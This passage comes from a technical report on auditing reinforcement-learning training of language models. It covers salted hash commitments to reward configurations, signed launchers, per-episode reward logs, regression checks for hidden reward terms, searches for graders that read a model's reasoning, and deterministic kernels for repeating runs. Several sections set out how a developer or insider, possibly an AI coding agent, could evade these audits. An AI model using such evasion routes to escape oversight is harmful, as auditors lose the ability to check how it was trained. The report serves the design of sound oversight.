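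The search is often easier than that, because developers copy each other's settings. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* reproduces published recipes with KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0, which an attacker would try first. Having several unknown values doesn't make the search much harder. With 1,000 candidates for each of the three weights and the KL coefficient, there are 10¹² combinations, which a graphics processor computing a billion hashes a second can test in under twenty minutes.

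The developer can make this guessing impractical by adding a salt, a long random string, to the file before hashing and keeping it secret. The attacker must then guess the coefficient and the salt together. RFC Editor's *RFC 9901*, a standard for revealing parts of a signed document, recommends at least 128 random bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different salts. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all with a single candidate value for the coefficient would take around 10²² years. To open the commitment, the developer gives the auditor the file and the salt. The developer still can't substitute a different file, because that would require a salt that produces the same hash, and nobody knows how to find one.

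A developer can also salt and hash every field separately and join the hashes under a Merkle root. It can then reveal the KL coefficient to the public and keep the length weight secret. Each field needs its own salt, since revealing a shared one would expose the other fields to guessing. The RFC also recommends adding decoy hashes where the number of fields would reveal something sensitive. Decoys protect personal data well but are poorly suited to an audit, because a developer could pass off an undisclosed reward bonus as a decoy. The auditor should therefore open every field, even if the public sees only a few.

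### What follows from a valid commitment

If the developer opens the commitment and every check succeeds, the auditor can conclude that a file with exactly this content existed by the time on the timestamp, and that someone able to use the signing key approved it. The checks do not show which configuration ran, because the developer could sign and post a length weight of 0.2 and then train with 0.02.

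The auditor can't conclude that the commitment came before the training. A timestamp of March 1 shows that the file existed by then, but the run may have started in February. The developer can supply some evidence of the order by writing the log's new root into the run's first records. Nobody could have known that value earlier, so those records must have been written after the commitment, though they could belong to a different run.

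*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) makes the broader point that releasing a model's code, data and weights doesn't prove that the code and data produced the weights. Repeating the training to check is expensive and may not give the same result.

A developer could also commit to many configurations and later reveal only the one that suits it. With ten possible values for each of the three weights, for example, it could commit to all 1,000 combinations and choose which to open after the run. Observers can't tell from salted hashes that they belong to alternative versions of one configuration. A Merkle root makes this easier, because one published value can cover all 1,000 files, and the developer needs only about ten hashes to show that any one of them was included.

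To prevent this, the auditor and developer can agree beforehand on one signing identity and a fixed file format, and number the runs. Only entries under that identity count, each entry covers one run, and the developer has to account for every number, including failed runs and small experiments. An honest developer may have hundreds of failed runs and small experiments, so the accounting takes a lot of work. The accounting also doesn't reveal runs that the developer never registered.

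### A launcher that refuses unsigned configurations

The launcher, the program that starts training jobs, could enforce the commitment automatically. It would resolve the configuration, hash it, and start the job only if it found a valid signature and a log entry for that hash. Someone who typed 0.02 instead of 0.2 would get an error message. This check would help protect against mistakes and against an insider who can change launch settings but not the launcher.

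But the auditor has only the launcher's records as evidence that it made this check. An administrator can replace the launcher, start a job without it or switch off the check. The training code can also pass the check and then fetch a weight from another server. The auditor therefore has to trust the launcher and its administrators instead of the person starting the run.

Standards for software provenance, the record of how a file was produced, make this transfer of trust explicit. Xygeni's *Attestation format* describes a record in in-toto, a widely used provenance format, as having a signed envelope, a statement that names the product, and a "predicate" that holds the claims about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of standards for secure software production, defines a predicate for builds. For a training run, the product would be the final checkpoint, the build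 parameters would be the reward configuration, and the dependencies would be the code, container and graders. Another field can hold the hash of the fully resolved configuration.

Every SLSA record must also name its builder, meaning all the software, hardware and people that a reader has to trust to run the job and describe it faithfully. If a developer trains on its own machines with its own launcher, the developer is the builder, and the record is just the developer's own account of the run. A cloud company could run the launcher and be the builder instead, if the auditor trusts it more.

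The SLSA rules also show how an enforced check can miss a setting. At the third build level, the record must include every parameter that an outside user of the platform can influence, but parameters set by the platform itself are optional because readers trust the platform. A KL coefficient that the launcher fills in could therefore be missing from a valid record. Even at this level, the list of dependencies is only "best effort". SLSA also allows developers to leave out parameters such as deadlines if analysis shows that they don't affect the result. In training, deadlines often would affect it, since stopping a run early changes the final checkpoint.

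Training teams would also face a problem that SLSA warns about. If someone evaluates settings on a personal workstation and then sends them to the server, the server can't determine where they came from. SLSA recommends that the platform read the configuration directly from version control. Researchers would then have to commit a change for every override, which is slower than typing it at launch but leaves a version that others can review.

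*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines several of these tools in a prototype built at Intel Labs. A small program runs beside the training job, hashes all of its inputs and outputs, and records changes to the weights, hyperparameters and configurations. For each stage, the program signs a record that includes the hashes of the input records, so a verifier can trace a model back through earlier stages. The records go into an extended version of Rekor.

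Atlas assumes that the model's producer and the computing provider may cheat, but that the log service and the verifiers are honest. It relies on hardware that can measure which code a machine loaded. The researchers tested it on fine-tuning two kinds of small model, a BERT text model and a tool for ranking search results. Neither test involved reinforcement learning, where responses are sent to graders that may run on other machines. The researchers also say that attestation remains difficult for graphics processors and other accelerators, which do most of the computation in training a large model.

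### Changes during the run

Developers often change settings partway through a run. If the configuration includes a schedule or an adaptive KL controller, the original commitment can cover the rule for those changes. An unplanned change needs an amendment. Suppose the answers are getting too short at step 1,200, and the team cuts the length weight from 0.2 to 0.1. The amendment contains the hash of the configuration being replaced, the complete new configuration and the step at which it takes effect. The team signs the amendment and posts it to the log before continuing the run.

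A step number doesn't always identify a single point in a run, because teams sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did after finding the misweighted training data described in the previous section. If a team returns to step 900 after passing step 1,200, the run will reach step 1,200 again, possibly with different weights. The amendment should therefore include the hash of the checkpoint from which training continues.

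An auditor can check that the amendments form an unbroken chain, but a change that nobody recorded leaves no gap in it. Aguirre and Millet expect competitive pressure to give developers many reasons to under-report unplanned changes. A missing amendment also does more lasting damage than a lapse in ordinary software development. SLSA's *Source*, the part of the standard that covers code changes, lets a project re-establish a lapsed control from a new version onward, and the team can first review all the code in that version. By contrast, if a training run used an unsigned reward weight from step 800 to step 1,200, the policy still carries the effects at step 2,000, even if every later setting was correct.

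### Who holds the keys

If insiders are a concern, no single person should be able to both approve a configuration and start the run. The highest level of SLSA's source standard requires two trusted people to agree to each change on a protected branch, the official line of a project's code. They must approve the final version, so nobody can alter it after the review. Approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, so a reward tested on an experimental branch needs new approval before it is copied into the main run.

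The standard defines a trusted person as a human, but lets organisations exempt "trusted robots", automated programs whose code and identity no single person can change. A developer whose AI agents write training code should be careful with this exemption, since the insider could be one of those agents.

The people who administer the launcher should not have access to the two approvers' keys. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the package description for the OpenSSF signing tool, lists support for PKCS #11, an interface to hardware devices that sign without releasing the private key. Sigstore's temporary certificates leave no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who takes over an approver's account can sign as that person. A public log lets the company check for signatures that nobody authorised. Sigstore gives this as a reason for logging signatures, with a rogue insider as its example. Someone has to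 monitor the log, as well as the administrators who can switch off the review rule.

None of these arrangements constrains management, which can instruct both approvers. An auditor who holds a third key and countersigns each configuration can be sure that the developer didn't backdate it, but doesn't see what the developer actually runs.

### Costs

Committing to a configuration takes very little computation. Hashing the configuration takes less than a millisecond, and a Rekor v2 entry takes a few seconds. The graders are the largest files to hash. A grader with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which one processor core hashes in two to three minutes at a gigabyte per second. Recording a whole run takes more computation. In preliminary tests, Spoczynski and colleagues found that Atlas added less than 8 percent to training time, mostly from generating the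 records, but these were small fine-tuning jobs and are weak evidence about the overhead for a run on thousands of processors.

Staff time is the larger cost. One engineer might need roughly two to four weeks to build the resolver and launcher check for a single training framework, and considerably longer at a company where many teams write environments differently. Reviewing a run with 20 amendments would add only 10 hours if two people each spent 15 minutes on every amendment. Leaving the processors idle at night while waiting for the second approver could easily cost more than the reviewers' time.

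### The four test cases

In the *changed weight* case, a commitment to the stored file doesn't reveal the problem, because that file has the disclosed weight of 0.2. If the launcher is honest, resolves the settings after the override and requires a signature on them, it stops the run unless the team signs a file with a weight of 0.02. If the team signs, the auditor sees that the weight differs from the disclosure.

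The commitment also does not reveal the *leaked input*. The developer may sign a configuration that excludes the policy's reasoning from the grader's input, along with code that passes that reasoning to the grader, and both hashes will be valid. The auditor gets a fixed copy of the code, which the developer can't quietly repair before the audit, but someone still has to read the code or inspect what the graders received to find the leak.

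Whether the *hidden term* can be detected depends on where the bonus is implemented. If it is in the committed reward code, a second reviewer or the auditor might find it, though a short condition in a large codebase is easy to miss. If it is in a separate service and the configuration contains only the service's address, the operator can add or remove the bonus without changing any hash.

A commitment made before training can't rule out undeclared steps after the recorded run, such as further training. If the developer also signs the last recorded checkpoint and releases the model's weights publicly, anyone can hash the released files and check whether they match the checkpoint. An in-toto policy can require this match automatically before release, which would stop an insider from releasing different weights unless they can change the policy or sign new records. Outsiders can't run the check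 if users reach the model only through the developer's servers, because they have no files to hash. A dishonest developer can also defeat the check by signing the further-trained weights and stating that they came directly from the committed configuration.

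## Logging each reward component

A signed configuration shows what a developer intended to run, but an auditor needs a record made during training, with an entry for every episode, to find out what was actually run. Most teams already track the average reward on a graph, but runs with different weights can produce the same graph. If the log records each reward component separately, an auditor can calculate which weights produced the total rewards.

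### The contents of a record

Suppose the worked example comes from step 140 of a run. The record for response 2, which is correct but long, could look like this.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Run, step, prompt and response number | 7, 140, 12, 2 | Whether any episodes are missing |
| Hashes of the prompt and response | Two 32-byte values | Which texts the scores belong to |
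| Policy version | Hash of the checkpoint from step 100, plus 39 updates | Which model wrote the response |
| Reward code and grader versions | Commit and grader hashes | Whether they match the signed configuration |
| Grader input | Full text, or its hash | Whether the grader received a forbidden field |
| Raw components | 1, 0.4, 1.0 | The total |
| Weights in force | 1.0, 0.5, −0.2 | The total, and any change of weights |
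| Total reward | 1.00 | The advantage |
| Advantage | 0.76 | The normalisation |
| KL estimate and coefficient | 0.03, 0.04 | The size of the KL penalty |

The log has to record the exact text that the software sent to the grader, because a description of the intended fields can be wrong in the same way as the configuration. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the TRL library's reference page for GRPO, explains that a custom reward function receives the prompts, the responses and any additional columns in the dataset. Someone who adds a column to the dataset therefore changes the information available to the grader without editing the reward code.

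The log should also mark a missing score with its own symbol, because a 0 would make a crashed grader look like a wrong answer. In TRL, a reward function can return no value for a response it doesn't apply to, and the trainer then leaves that component out of the response's reward. NVIDIA's software for training environments similarly counts a result without a numeric reward as unscored and flags samples whose reward isn't a valid measurement.

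### Chaining the records

The developer needs to fix these records soon after writing them, or it could edit them before the audit. Take a run of 1,000 steps with 512 prompts per step and 8 responses to each prompt. Every step produces 4,096 records, which the software can combine into one Merkle root, m_t. It then computes

c_t = H(c_{t−1}, m_t)

where H is the hash function and c_{t−1} is the value from the previous step. Each c therefore depends on every record so far. The developer posts the latest value to a public log at intervals, for instance every ten steps.

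Suppose an engineer later changes the length weight in one record of step 140 from 0.02 to 0.2. The change alters m_140, c_140 and every later value in the chain, so the chain no longer matches what the developer published. Before the first publication after step 140, the engineer could have made the same edit unnoticed, so the interval between publications determines how many steps can be rewritten without detection.

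The auditor should also count the records. Training software often discards responses that arrive late or come from a crashed environment, so the log needs an entry for each discarded response, with the reason. Otherwise, the developer could explain any missing records as routine discards.

### Recovering the weights

The simplest check is to recompute each total from its logged components. In the changed-weight case, the four recorded totals are 1.29, 1.18, 0.39 and 0.10, while the disclosed weights give 1.20, 1.00, 0.30 and 0.10. The differences, called residuals, are 0.09, 0.18, 0.09 and 0. These are exactly 0.18 times the four length penalties, so the run's length weight must have been 0.02 instead of the disclosed 0.2.

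An auditor can also calculate the weights without a disclosure. Response 4 is incorrect and has no length penalty, so its total of 0.10 comes entirely from its preference score of 0.2, and the preference weight must be 0.5. Response 3 then gives a length weight of 0.02, and response 1 gives a correctness weight of 1. The auditor can check these weights against response 2, where 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.02 × 1 equals the recorded total of 1.18.

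With thousands of episodes, the auditor can use linear regression, which finds the constant w₀ and the weights w_k that minimise

Σ (r_i − w₀ − Σ w_k s_ik)²

Here r_i is the recorded total of episode i and s_ik is its score on component k. Regressing the totals on the scores is useful even if the log has a field for the weights, because that field may be a copy of the configuration file, whereas the regression uses the recorded totals. If the trainer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, the auditor includes the KL estimate as another component, and its recovered weight is −β.

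Some components always vary together, so a regression can't determine their separate weights. If every correct answer also has the right format and every incorrect one doesn't, weights of 1.0 for correctness and 0.2 for format give the same totals as weights of 0.7 and 0.5. The rewards in those episodes are the same either way, but the auditor can't confirm that the run used the disclosed pair.

The auditor should fit the weights separately for each step and plot them. Suppose the length weight is 0.2 for the first 900 steps and 0.02 for the last 100. A single regression over the whole run would give about 0.18, which looks like a small error, while the plot would show a sudden drop at step 900. The auditor can then look for a signed amendment at that step. The auditor should do the same for the KL coefficient if an adaptive controller sets it. Even for a fixed coefficient, a logged value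 is better than an assumed default. verl's *Config Explanation*, the training library's settings guide, lists a coefficient of 0.005 in its sample settings but gives the default as 0.001 in the explanation below them.

### Unexplained residuals

Training software usually stores rewards to about seven significant digits. If the log has every component and the reward is a plain weighted sum, the residuals should be around a millionth or smaller, and any larger residual needs an explanation.

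The size and pattern of the residuals help the auditor find what the disclosed formula leaves out. In the worked example, a cap of 1 on the total reward would leave a residual of −0.20 for response 1 and none for the others. Residuals that appear only when the formula gives more than 1 therefore suggest clipping. A hidden bonus for a product name would leave a residual of 0.5 in some episodes and none in the rest. The auditor could identify the name by comparing the words in those responses with the words in the others.

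Averages and overall measures of fit would not reveal this bonus. If 0.1 percent of episodes receive an extra 0.5 and the reward varies as much as in the example, a regression on the three disclosed components still explains about 99.9 percent of the variation in reward. The auditor has to sort the residuals and examine the largest.

Someone could also add the bonus after the software has recorded the total. Response 4 would then have a logged advantage of −0.50, although the four logged totals, including its own of 0.10, imply −1.19. An auditor can detect this by recomputing the advantages. The same check detects an undisclosed change in the order of weighting and normalising, which would give response 2 an advantage of 0.51 instead of 0.76. If the log contains advantages but no totals, the auditor can recover only the ratios between the weights, because dividing by the standard deviation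 removes their scale.

### Searching what the graders received

An auditor has to search the grader inputs to find out whether a grader scored the wrong text, because arithmetic can't reveal this. OpenAI did this when it found that some of its graders had read the policy's reasoning. According to the Mexican news site SDP Noticias, OpenAI's automated system uses regular expressions (text-matching patterns) to raise an alert when reasoning appears in the reward process.

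The system caught three kinds of grading that had included the model's reasoning. One rewarded useful episodes, another penalised unnecessary requests for confirmation, and the third penalised the model for following a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the model reads. The affected models included several versions from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking, but not GPT-5.5. A developer can scan past runs, as OpenAI did, only if it has kept the grader inputs or can reconstruct them.

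Published figures for the share of affected samples conflict. SDP Noticias reports less than 0.6 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking and less than 1.5 percent for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, whereas Redwood Research gives 1.5 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood may have used the smaller model's figure, or OpenAI may have changed the figure when it revised its post. At 0.6 percent, Redwood's example of a grader that punishes mentions of power-seeking would involve 6 episodes in a million instead of 15.

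Neither account includes the patterns or an estimate of how many leaks they miss. A pattern that matches the markers around a model's reasoning would catch a leak if the software passed on the whole transcript. It would miss reasoning that another program had summarised, translated or stripped of its markers, and a score that the software computed from the reasoning, such as its length. It could also raise false alarms when a model discusses those markers in its answer.

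If the log includes the policy's reasoning, the auditor can check whether any sequence of, say, twenty words from it also appears in the grader's input. This catches reasoning copied without its markers, but not paraphrased reasoning. To catch paraphrases, an engineer can test each environment before training with two dummy episodes that have identical answers but different reasoning. If the grader's inputs differ, some of the reasoning is reaching the grader in some form. The test can still miss a leak that occurs only under conditions the dummy episodes don't reproduce.

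Redwood thinks OpenAI's detector may reliably solve this particular problem. It worries more that companies will make other mistakes of the same kind, and a search only finds the forbidden fields that someone thought to look for.

### What training libraries log by default

TRL records the mean and standard deviation of each reward function, along with the average weighted total, every ten steps. It doesn't save the responses unless the user asks for them. It records the KL distance only if the user sets a nonzero KL coefficient, since the default is zero.

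An auditor can check the disclosed weights against these averages, because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. In the worked example, all three components average 0.5, so the disclosed weights give a mean reward of 0.65. If the run had used a length weight of 0.02, the logged mean would be 0.74. Given enough entries with different averages, an auditor could solve for all the weights, as long as every function scores every response. The hidden bonus would raise the mean by only 0.0005, and the auditor couldn't tell from the log which episodes had received it. TRL's listed metrics also don't include advantages, so the auditor couldn't confirm whether the run weighted the rewards before or after normalising them, which is a setting in TRL.

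Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, keeps more records. Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs* describes a file with one record per episode, containing its rewards and other metrics. The service also saves the run's configuration and any uncommitted code changes at the start. However, by default it saves full transcripts and reward breakdowns for only four groups of responses per step. With 512 groups of 8 responses per step, that is 32,000 of the run's 4.1 million episodes. If the saved groups were a random sample, about 32 of those episodes would contain the hidden bonus. If the software always saves the first four groups, someone who knows this could keep the bonus out of them.

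NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification* describes graders for NeMo Gym, the company's library for building training environments. These graders return both a single reward and a list of its components. The summary statistics skip that list, so a component appears in them only if the environment's developer also declares it as a separate field. If the developer forgets this step, the total is still correct and the report looks plausible without the component.

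In verl, the user can supply one custom scoring function. In an older version of verl's source code, the trainer receives a single set of rewards and a dictionary of extra information, which includes the reward components only if the scoring function adds them. Trinity-RFT, a training framework from the AgentScope project, has a metrics function adapted from verl's. AgentScope's *trinity.trainer.verl.utils module* lists the mean, maximum and minimum of the scores, rewards and advantages, but does not break them down by component. Trinity-RFT can also report averages for named scores such as accuracy and format, according to AgentScope's *Monitor Metrics Reference*.

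None of these defaults provides the record in the table above. They help engineers notice when training goes wrong, and averages are usually enough for that.

### Storage, staff time and confidentiality

The reward components take up little space. In the example run of 4,096,000 episodes, storing ten components per episode at 8 bytes each takes about 330 megabytes. Six 32-byte hashes per record add about 790 megabytes. Transcripts are much larger, at about 131 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens per episode and 4 bytes per token. If three graders each receive a different version of the full text, storing all three versions adds about 390 gigabytes.

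At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the transcripts costs less than three dollars a month. Even a run of ten trillion tokens, the size Redwood assumed for illustration, would produce 40 terabytes of transcripts, which would cost about $800 a month to store.

Adapting the environments takes longer. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for the environment library OpenEnv, explains that each environment used to have its own reward logic, with no standard interface. Rubrics give developers a common way to build a reward from separate criteria, but they have to convert older environments. If each conversion took half a day, one engineer would need about fifteen weeks to convert 147 environments, the number used in the *Avalon-M1* run.

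Confidentiality is a harder problem, because transcripts can contain users' conversations, dangerous technical material and the developer's own grading instructions. A simple mistake can expose this material. For example, TRL can save responses to an online repository, which is public unless the user or their organisation has made repositories private by default.

The developer can keep the transcripts on its own machines and give the auditor the numbers and salted hashes. But the auditor can't search a hash for forbidden fields, so they have to read the inputs on site or run a search program there that returns only counts. The program should recompute each input's hash to confirm that the text it searches matches the log.

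If a user asks for a conversation to be deleted, the developer can delete both the text and its salt. The hash stays in place, so the chain remains intact, but the auditor can no longer check that episode. A developer could also use deletions to remove awkward evidence, so the log should include a count of them.

The numbers can be sensitive too. Redwood says that OpenAI's post leaves out the scale of its reinforcement learning because that information is commercially sensitive. A complete log would reveal that scale to the auditor. Publishing a value every ten steps would also let competitors count the steps. The developer can avoid this by publishing at fixed times, such as once an hour.

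### Who writes the log

All these checks depend on records written by the software being audited, so the records could be consistent with each other and still describe the updates inaccurately.

Even if the developer is honest, a bug can make the logged rewards differ from those used in the update. Suppose the trainer uses a length weight of 0.02, but the logging function recalculates the total reward using a weight of 0.2 from the stored configuration. For response 2, the update uses 1.18 and the log contains 1.00. If the function also calculates the advantages from its own totals, every check succeeds. Engineers can prevent this bug by logging the values in memory that the update uses, rather than recalculating them. A dishonest developer can still log false values, and invented training statistics can look as plausible as real ones.

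A separate service, run by staff who have no control over the training job, could write the log instead. The trainer sends each response to this service, which passes it to the graders, applies the weights, writes the record and returns the total. NeMo Gym already places its graders on a server outside the trainer, so developers who use it could put the log there. An insider who can change only the launch settings could no longer alter the weights or the record. The service can also record exactly what each grader receives, as long as the trainer can't contact the graders directly.

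But the service has no record of what the trainer does with the total. The trainer could add a bonus, scale the reward or ignore it. If the service also calculated the advantages, some of these changes would be ruled out, but the trainer would still apply the advantages. The trainer could also send one text for grading and train on another, so the auditor needs a way to compare the hashes in the log with the texts used in the update.

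Splitting the work makes training less reliable, because the run has to wait whenever the service fails. Management can also give orders to both teams, just as it can to two approvers. If an outside organisation ran the service, management would lose that control over the record, but the organisation would see the developer's prompts, responses and grading instructions.

### The four test cases

In the *changed weight* case, an auditor can work out the length weight of 0.02 from the log if it contains the totals that the update used. Even TRL's default averages would be enough. If the logging function instead recalculates the totals from the stored configuration, the log matches the disclosure and the auditor misses the change.

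Recomputing the totals doesn't reveal the *leaked input*, because the arithmetic is correct. If the software passed the reasoning to the grader word for word, a search of the grader inputs should find it in about 328,000 of the 4.1 million episodes. The auditor can't find the leak if the log contains only scores and hashes.

The *hidden term* leaves about 4,100 residuals of 0.5 if the code adds the bonus outside the logged components. If a separate grading service added the bonus to the preference score instead, it would leave no residual. Giving response 4 the full bonus would require raising that score from 0.2 to 1.2, and the auditor could notice that it exceeds the maximum of 1. A bonus of 0.3 would raise the score to only 0.8, which looks ordinary.

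The log does not show undeclared training steps after its last entry. Comparing the released weights with a signed checkpoint hash can show that the weights differ from that checkpoint, but not what happened in between. A separate grading service would have a record of the extra training only if that training used its graders.

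## When a training computation can be repeated exactly

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the developer's logs can repeat part of the training and compare the results, either by scoring recorded episodes again or by rerunning some of the weight updates. A mismatch is evidence of a problem only if repeating an honestly reported run would have produced a match, and with standard software it often wouldn't. The same code can produce slightly different numbers from the same inputs, and in reinforcement learning a slight difference can lead to a different response, reward and update. Engineers can now prevent much of this variation, but most of their methods slow the computation and work only under fixed conditions.

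### How the order of additions changes a result

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. The forum post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which summarizes a Thinking Machines article of the same name, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

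The order of addition can also change the result with ordinary numbers. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example using 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding them in that order gives about 23.3828144, while adding 0.2 before the longer number gives 23.3828125. The sums differ by only about two millionths, but they round to 23.390625 and 23.375 in 16 bits because the smaller sum is exactly halfway between those two values.

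A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single internal value. A graphics processor (GPU) splits this sum into blocks, adds up each block and combines the results. The kernel, which is the program that carries out one operation on the GPU, splits the sum differently depending on several conditions.

GPU kernels repeat exactly if the batch, the set of requests that the GPU processes together, is the same, but the batch changes with the traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size can change the size and order of the blocks in which a kernel adds numbers. Thinking Machines argued in September 2025 that this is the main reason why the same prompt gets different answers. In the computation that produces a model's output, there is "usually not a single atomic add present", according to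 the passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Many engineers had blamed these instructions, which let parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

The software that runs the model also chooses between kernels according to the batch, and only measurement shows whether two of them give the same results. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *DETENT* that 18 configurations of one kernel gave identical results, while two settings of another gave different values for 31 of 32 output probabilities.

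The number of GPUs that share a model also affects whether a computation repeats exactly. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and some layers need a sum across all the GPUs, so four GPUs group the additions differently from two. Different types of GPU also divide the work differently.

In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran the model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems with fixed random seeds, using 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. On average, the model produced 12 different responses to each problem.

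The quality of the answers may hardly change even when their wording does. When Xin and colleagues varied only the load on a 30-billion-parameter model, 790 of 1,319 answers to school mathematics problems changed in wording and 33 changed in final result. Accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. Most users would have no reason to care, but an auditor comparing the texts would find a mismatch in more than half of the problems.

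### From one token to a different run

A model writes a response one token at a time. For each token, the software draws a random number and picks the candidate whose share of the range from 0 to 1 contains that number. Suppose the first candidate has a probability of 0.5000 in the original run and 0.5001 in the repeat. If both runs draw 0.50005, the original picks the second candidate and the repeat picks the first. All later tokens depend on this one, so the two responses may have little in common from then on. Even if this happened at only one token in 10,000, about 55 percent of 8,000-token responses would differ between the runs.

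If the changed response ends in a wrong answer, the advantages of the other responses in its group change too. In the worked example, if response 2 becomes incorrect and its other scores stay the same, its reward falls from 1.00 to 0 and its advantage from 0.76 to −0.84. Response 4's advantage rises from −1.19 to −0.63, although the response itself is unchanged. The next update is therefore different, and the changed policy writes the responses for the following step. When a model learns by imitating fixed texts, rounding differences also alter the weights, but the texts stay the same.

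Reinforcement learning has a further complication, because developers usually generate responses with one program, the rollout engine, and compute updates with another, the training engine. The two use different kernels and often spread the model over different numbers of GPUs, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token under the same weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the mismatch for token t as

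δ_t = log π_train(t) − log π_rollout(t)

where π is the probability that each engine assigns. In its experiments the average mismatch was small, but for some tokens it came close to 1, which means that one engine gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

A mismatch between the rollout and training engines can ruin a run whose reward configuration is exactly as disclosed. The paper trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on eight H100 GPUs. With matched engines, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With the standard rollout engine vLLM, the outcome depended on which engine supplied the older policy's probabilities for its response, which are needed to compute the ratio ρ in the training objective. Few people would think of this setting as part of the reward. When the training engine recomputed the probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.40 within 650 steps and was near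 zero after step 1,665. When the software used the probabilities vLLM had recorded, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. An auditor who repeated an honest run with a different engine could therefore get a very different model and wrongly suspect the developer.

Average statistics might not show that a run is deteriorating. While the recomputed version deteriorated, its estimates of the KL distance between the current and older policies stayed close to the healthy run's for 700 steps.

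### Methods that fix the order

Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. In one test, a job that took 26 seconds with standard vLLM took 42 seconds with the new kernels, according to the forum summary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) puts the throughput penalty at 61.5 percent, but that figure is the increase in time, which corresponds to about 38 percent less throughput. Hatta also reports that the developers of SGLang, another engine, later reduced the overhead to about 34 percent.

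LLM-42, a system published in 2026, generates tokens with the fast kernels, replays them with a fixed order of additions, and goes back to the first token that differs. The user can request this check for only some of the traffic, which saves time in a public service but not in an audited training run, where every episode has to be repeatable.

The tree-based kernels of Zhang and colleagues also give the same result when the number of GPUs changes. For a sum of eight parts, the kernels always compute ((1+2)+(3+4)) + ((5+6)+(7+8)). One GPU can compute the whole sum, or two GPUs can each compute one half and then add the halves, and every intermediate result is the same. This allows the rollout engine to use four GPUs per copy of the model while the training engine uses one. In a small reinforcement learning run, the probabilities from the two engines matched bit for bit.

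VeXact, the matched rollout engine in the experiment above, uses the training engine's model code and kernels with a fixed order of additions. Its developers built it to study the mismatch. They report that its speed is reasonable for practical training but don't say how much slower it is.

Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels already run their operations in a fixed order, and that the variation arises when the engine chooses between kernels. Their system, Detent, finds the few values through which the batch influences that choice and replaces them with constants. The engineer selects these constants before the run to suit the expected traffic. An auditor needs the same constants to repeat a result, so the signed configuration should include them.

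DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek (2026) also describes how it made the backward pass, the part of training that computes how each weight should change, repeatable. Atomic adds cause trouble there because many processors add to the same total. DeepSeek gives each processor its own storage area and then adds the areas together in a fixed order. An auditor who wants to repeat an update needs a repeatable backward pass as well as matching probabilities.

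| Method | What can change without altering the result | Model and hardware | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels | Batch | Qwen3-8B, GPU type not given | 62% more time |
| LLM-42, all requests repeatable | Batch | Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 | 22–55% less throughput |
| Tree-based kernels | Batch, number of GPUs | Qwen3-8B, four H20s | 22–63% more time |
| VeXact | Batch, rollout or training engine | Qwen3-1.7B on 8 H100s, Qwen3-30B-A3B on 64 | No figure |
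| Detent | Batch, rollout or training engine | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | 4–17% more time per token |
| DeepSeek-V4 kernels | Batch, training or inference | DeepSeek-V4, NVIDIA GPUs | "Minimal", no figure |

These figures come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable. The LLM-42 figure combines two ratios measured by Xin and colleagues, who adapted the system to their own software and have a competing product. Their version ran about as fast as the original, but they changed one of their planned checks after it failed. The same team found that the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. The highest values come from overloaded servers where requests kept piling up, so they probably overstate the slowdown for a well-planned training run.

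For reinforcement learning, Detent's most relevant figure is the time for a whole training step, which rose by up to 18 percent. On a run with a million dollars of GPU time, that would increase the cost by as much as $180,000.

Developers may accept this overhead for their own reasons, since matched engines can keep training from collapsing. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward in the standard run fell from 0.733 to 0.436, while the Detent run reached 0.843. But Xin and colleagues chose a training recipe already known to collapse, so the result gives little indication of how often ordinary runs would benefit. In the VeXact experiments, combining statistical corrections that limit the influence of mismatched tokens and reject badly mismatched responses made training nearly as stable as matched engines did. A developer interested only in stability could use those corrections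 instead, leaving the auditor with a run that nobody can repeat exactly.

A setting called "deterministic" may also cover less than an auditor expects. SGLang's deterministic mode gave repeatable responses when every request in the batch used ordinary random sampling, but the responses changed in all 20 tests where one neighbouring request used a different sampling method. Detent's guarantee applies only to one model on one hardware and software setup. Some 8-bit number formats use a scaling factor computed from the whole batch, so a response depends on the other requests in the batch even if every kernel adds in a fixed order.

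### Repeating a run on another type of GPU

An auditor may not have the developer's type of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues addressed this problem in 2024, before the batch-invariant kernels appeared. They could repeat a run exactly on the same type of GPU, but different types produced different weights even with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings.

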